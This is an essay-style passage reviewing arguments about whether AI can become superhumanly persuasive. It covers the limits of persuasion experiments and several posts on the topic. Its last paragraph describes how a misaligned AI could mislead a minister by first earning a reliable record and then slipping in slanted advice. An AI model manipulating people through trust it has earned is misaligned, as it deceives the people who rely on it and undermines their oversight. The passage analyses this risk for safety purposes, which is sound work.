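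The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. It criticises earlier tests for asking people to do things that require little sacrifice or that many do willingly, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. Tests that ask people to sign a petition or donate £1 have the same weakness, so the prediction remains largely untested. The essay's broader reason for the prediction is that humans are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. That looks less secure now that AI has beaten world-champion debaters, even if it needed more words to do so.

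Researchers can't test the prediction properly, because it would be wrong to harm people to find out whether AI can talk them into harming themselves. Their experiments also pair people with a stranger for a few minutes, usually for pay. The persuasion techniques they name in their instructions come from existing research on people. A much stronger system might find methods that no human has thought of, as AlphaZero found chess plans that grandmasters had to learn. We can't predict how well such methods would work from how well Gemini uses guilt.

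Persuasion may still have limits that no amount of intelligence removes. *Levels of superpersuasion* compares persuading by talk alone to playing chess with half the pieces, where even a superhuman program would lose to a mediocre player. An AI given 500 words to persuade someone to kill their grandmother would probably fail, however clever it was. The post considers it unlikely that AI will become more persuasive than a charismatic leader who is tailored to each follower or present in vast numbers. That level would still be worrying, because ordinary charismatic leaders have persuaded people to do terrible things.

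*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a very capable AI may not need a salesman's charisma, because it would usually be in people's interest to believe it. The danger then depends on whether they would notice the occasional slanted advice and look into it. A minister whose AI adviser has been right about the budget for two years will probably listen to it about a treaty as well. To mislead that minister, the AI would need a good record more than an understanding of the minister's weaknesses.
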